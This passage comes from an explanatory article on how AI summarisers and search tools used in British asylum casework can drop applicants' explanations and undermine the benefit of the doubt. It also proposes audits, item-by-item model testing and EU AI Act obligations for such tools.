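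Less is known about the search tool. In the pilot survey, 79% of officials were confident that its answers matched the country notes, but the evaluation doesn't include a measured error rate. Norris said in April 2026 that specialists were still testing the tool. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The chief inspector of borders, Tuckett (2026), found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. His inspectors also found that officials had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, though managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. Testing the burden rule in an office's approved tool doesn't cover other chatbots that officials use.

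### How a summary can defeat the benefit of the doubt

Suppose the schoolteacher who gave two dates for his arrest had applied in Britain. The summary of his interview notes both dates but leaves out his explanation that he remembered a market day and had guessed the date on the form.

In Britain, as in the EU, a coherent and plausible account is one of the conditions for the benefit of the doubt. An official who relies on the summary sees a contradiction that the teacher apparently couldn't explain, so she finds that his account fails this condition. She then treats the arrest as unproven and refuses the claim, and her decision letter could still state the rule correctly.

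She also has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. In the pilot, the summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. The teacher would spot the gap at once if he saw the summary, but the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it uses the tool. He would find out only if the refusal letter mentioned the dates, and he would then have to appeal.

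This is an inference from how the tool works and what the rule requires, not a documented case. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) argues that there is a similar risk that a summary will filter out relevant evidence and the official will never consider it.

An omission can also help an applicant, for instance if the summary drops the second date. But an applicant has to meet every condition, so omissions can easily damage a claim that rests on several explanations. If a claim rests on four, and the summary keeps each one 95% of the time, it keeps all four only about 81% of the time (assuming the losses are independent). The summary may also be more likely to keep the discrepancy than the explanation, because two dates fit on one line and an explanation may be spread over several answers. This last point is a guess, but an office could test it.

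The Home Office answers that officials have to read the transcript anyway. The barristers accept that no problem arises if they do, but suspect that many don't, because it is hard to see how the tool would save time if every official read the full transcript. Illingworth makes much the same argument, noting that the 23 minutes saved are time that would have been spent reviewing transcripts.

Officials could be saving time without skipping the transcript, since people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. Officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and none of those interviewed thought it had influenced their decisions. But people may not notice such an influence, and these officials work under heavy pressure. In Tuckett's survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output over its quality.

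Decisions were also poor before the summariser came into use. Inspectors calculated that only 54% of sampled decisions in the year to October 2025 met the department's quality standard, which weakens any argument for simply going back to unaided work. Explanations can also get lost in the interview. Inspectors saw cases in which interviewers had asked applicants to limit their answers. If the teacher's interviewer had cut him off before he mentioned the market day, even a perfect summary of the transcript would have left it out.

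### Summaries of matched refugee claims

Summaries may also lose more for some groups of claimants than for others. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), a set of tests for anti-Muslim bias, includes a task in which a model summarises a refugee's case file in one paragraph for the person who will decide the claim. The versions of each file differ only in whether the claimant is Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. The evidence is deliberately ambiguous, so that either outcome would be reasonable. The test compares how favourable the results are across versions.

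The draft describes its numerical results as placeholders, so the gap it reports on this task, 14 to 27 percentage points against Muslim claimants, can't be cited as a finding.

The design is still worth borrowing, with some changes. A secular applicant may face a danger that a Muslim applicant from the same town doesn't, so a summary that is more favourable to one of them may be correct. A tester could avoid mistaking such a difference for bias by using claims in which religion doesn't affect the risk, or by checking whether the summary of each version keeps the same explanations.

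The main measure also averages the size of the gap and ignores its direction. Models' answers vary somewhat between runs, so even two runs on an identical file would produce a gap above zero. The tester should run identical files twice to see how large that gap is, or use the signed version of the measure that Mohammad and Sheikh also propose, in which random differences tend to cancel out.

### Veterans' claims and arbitration

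Other bodies use automation where a burden rule applies. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has used it since 2021 to gather medical evidence for some disability claims, but staff make the decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. It drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. A limited search found no published account of how either system handles the burden of proof.

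In veterans' claims, the main question is whether the official gets all the evidence for both sides. If a tool collected only medical records, the official might not see letters from the veteran's family, which the department must also consider. Nearly balanced evidence would then seem to weigh against the veteran.

In arbitration on documents alone, nobody can question a witness, so more facts may stay unproven. A reviewer needs to know which facts the aid's draft treats as unproven and which party loses because of that. If the draft only states that the contractor finished late, the reviewer can't tell whether the documents prove it or the contractor failed to prove that it finished on time.

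### Checks an office can run

An office can start by recording each finding separately from the rule applied to it. Here is an entry for the teacher, based on the faulty summary.

| Item in the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact in issue | Whether police arrested him |
| Finding | Unproven |
| Reason | Two dates for the arrest, no explanation |
| Where the evidence is | First form; interview, question 61 |
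| Condition he fails | Coherent and plausible account |
| Rule applied | He must prove the arrest; no benefit of the doubt |
| Tool and version | Summariser, model and prompt in use that day |

A reviewer who reads on from question 61 will find the market day within a minute. The reference to question 61 may also lead the official to find it herself before she signs. The barristers also want an audit trail, to confirm that officials have not disregarded the original evidence, but a log can show only that someone opened the transcript, not that they read it.

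The office can also use the log to pick out refusals that rest on an unproven fact, where a lost explanation is most likely to have changed the result. If 3% of these refusals contain such an error, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The office should check some grants too, because looking only for wrongful refusals could push officials towards granting everything. Tuckett reports that Home Office staff reviewed 47 grants in August and September 2025, before the summariser's rollout, and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision.

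A reviewer comparing a summary with its transcript should read the transcript and list the important facts and explanations before looking at the summary. Someone who starts with the summary will tend to overlook what it omits. The reviewer should then count inventions, distortions and omissions separately, and note whom each one helps. A summary that omits an explanation for a discrepancy should fail, whatever its other scores.

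The barristers suggest that an index might serve officials better than a summary. In the teacher's case, it could list every answer about the date of the arrest and leave the official to read them. An index can also miss an entry, but it doesn't give the official a finished account to rely on instead of the transcript.

Claimants can catch some of the remaining errors. They can already correct the interview record, and the barristers argue that claimants or their advisers should also see the tools' output before the decision. This takes time, and many claimants would need a translator, but mistakes are expensive. The barristers cite a press report that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If an official's time costs £30 an hour, the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50, so one avoidable appeal cancels the savings from about 350 cases. The office must not treat a claimant's silence as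 agreement with the summary, because that would give the claimant the new burden of finding and correcting the department's mistakes.

The office should repeat its tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that a language model's behaviour stays unpredictable even with feedback and added constraints. The office could keep a fixed set of transcripts containing 100 important explanations and, if the tool also proposes findings or outcomes, test files that swap the burden of proof. It should compare the results item by item, because a better total can hide a new fault. For example, if the old model keeps 92 of the explanations and the new one keeps 93, the new model may have recovered seven that the old one lost and dropped six that it kept. If those six all explain late applications, the new model has a fault in how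 it handles such explanations.

### What the EU AI Act requires

An asylum authority in an EU country would have to follow the EU's AI Act when using these tools, but the Act doesn't govern the Home Office's use of them because Britain is outside the EU. The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help authorities examine asylum applications, including assessing how reliable the evidence is. The same classification applies to systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and to similar uses in arbitration.

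Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, provided they don't materially influence the decision or profile people. A company selling an interview summariser might argue that a summary is preparatory. That argument is weak if officials rely on the summary, because an explanation missing from it can then decide the claim.

The duties for these high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, begin on 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 allows until 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use.

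Providers will have to manage risks to fundamental rights, test for accuracy, build in automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the risk of trusting it too much. An authority that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor its performance, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The authority has to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case, which the Home Office doesn't do. Anyone the decision significantly affects can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

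None of these duties mentions the burden of proof. A provider could report that 95% of a summariser's statements are accurate without checking whether the summaries keep the explanations that the benefit of the doubt depends on. An authority that wants this checked should require it in the purchase contract.
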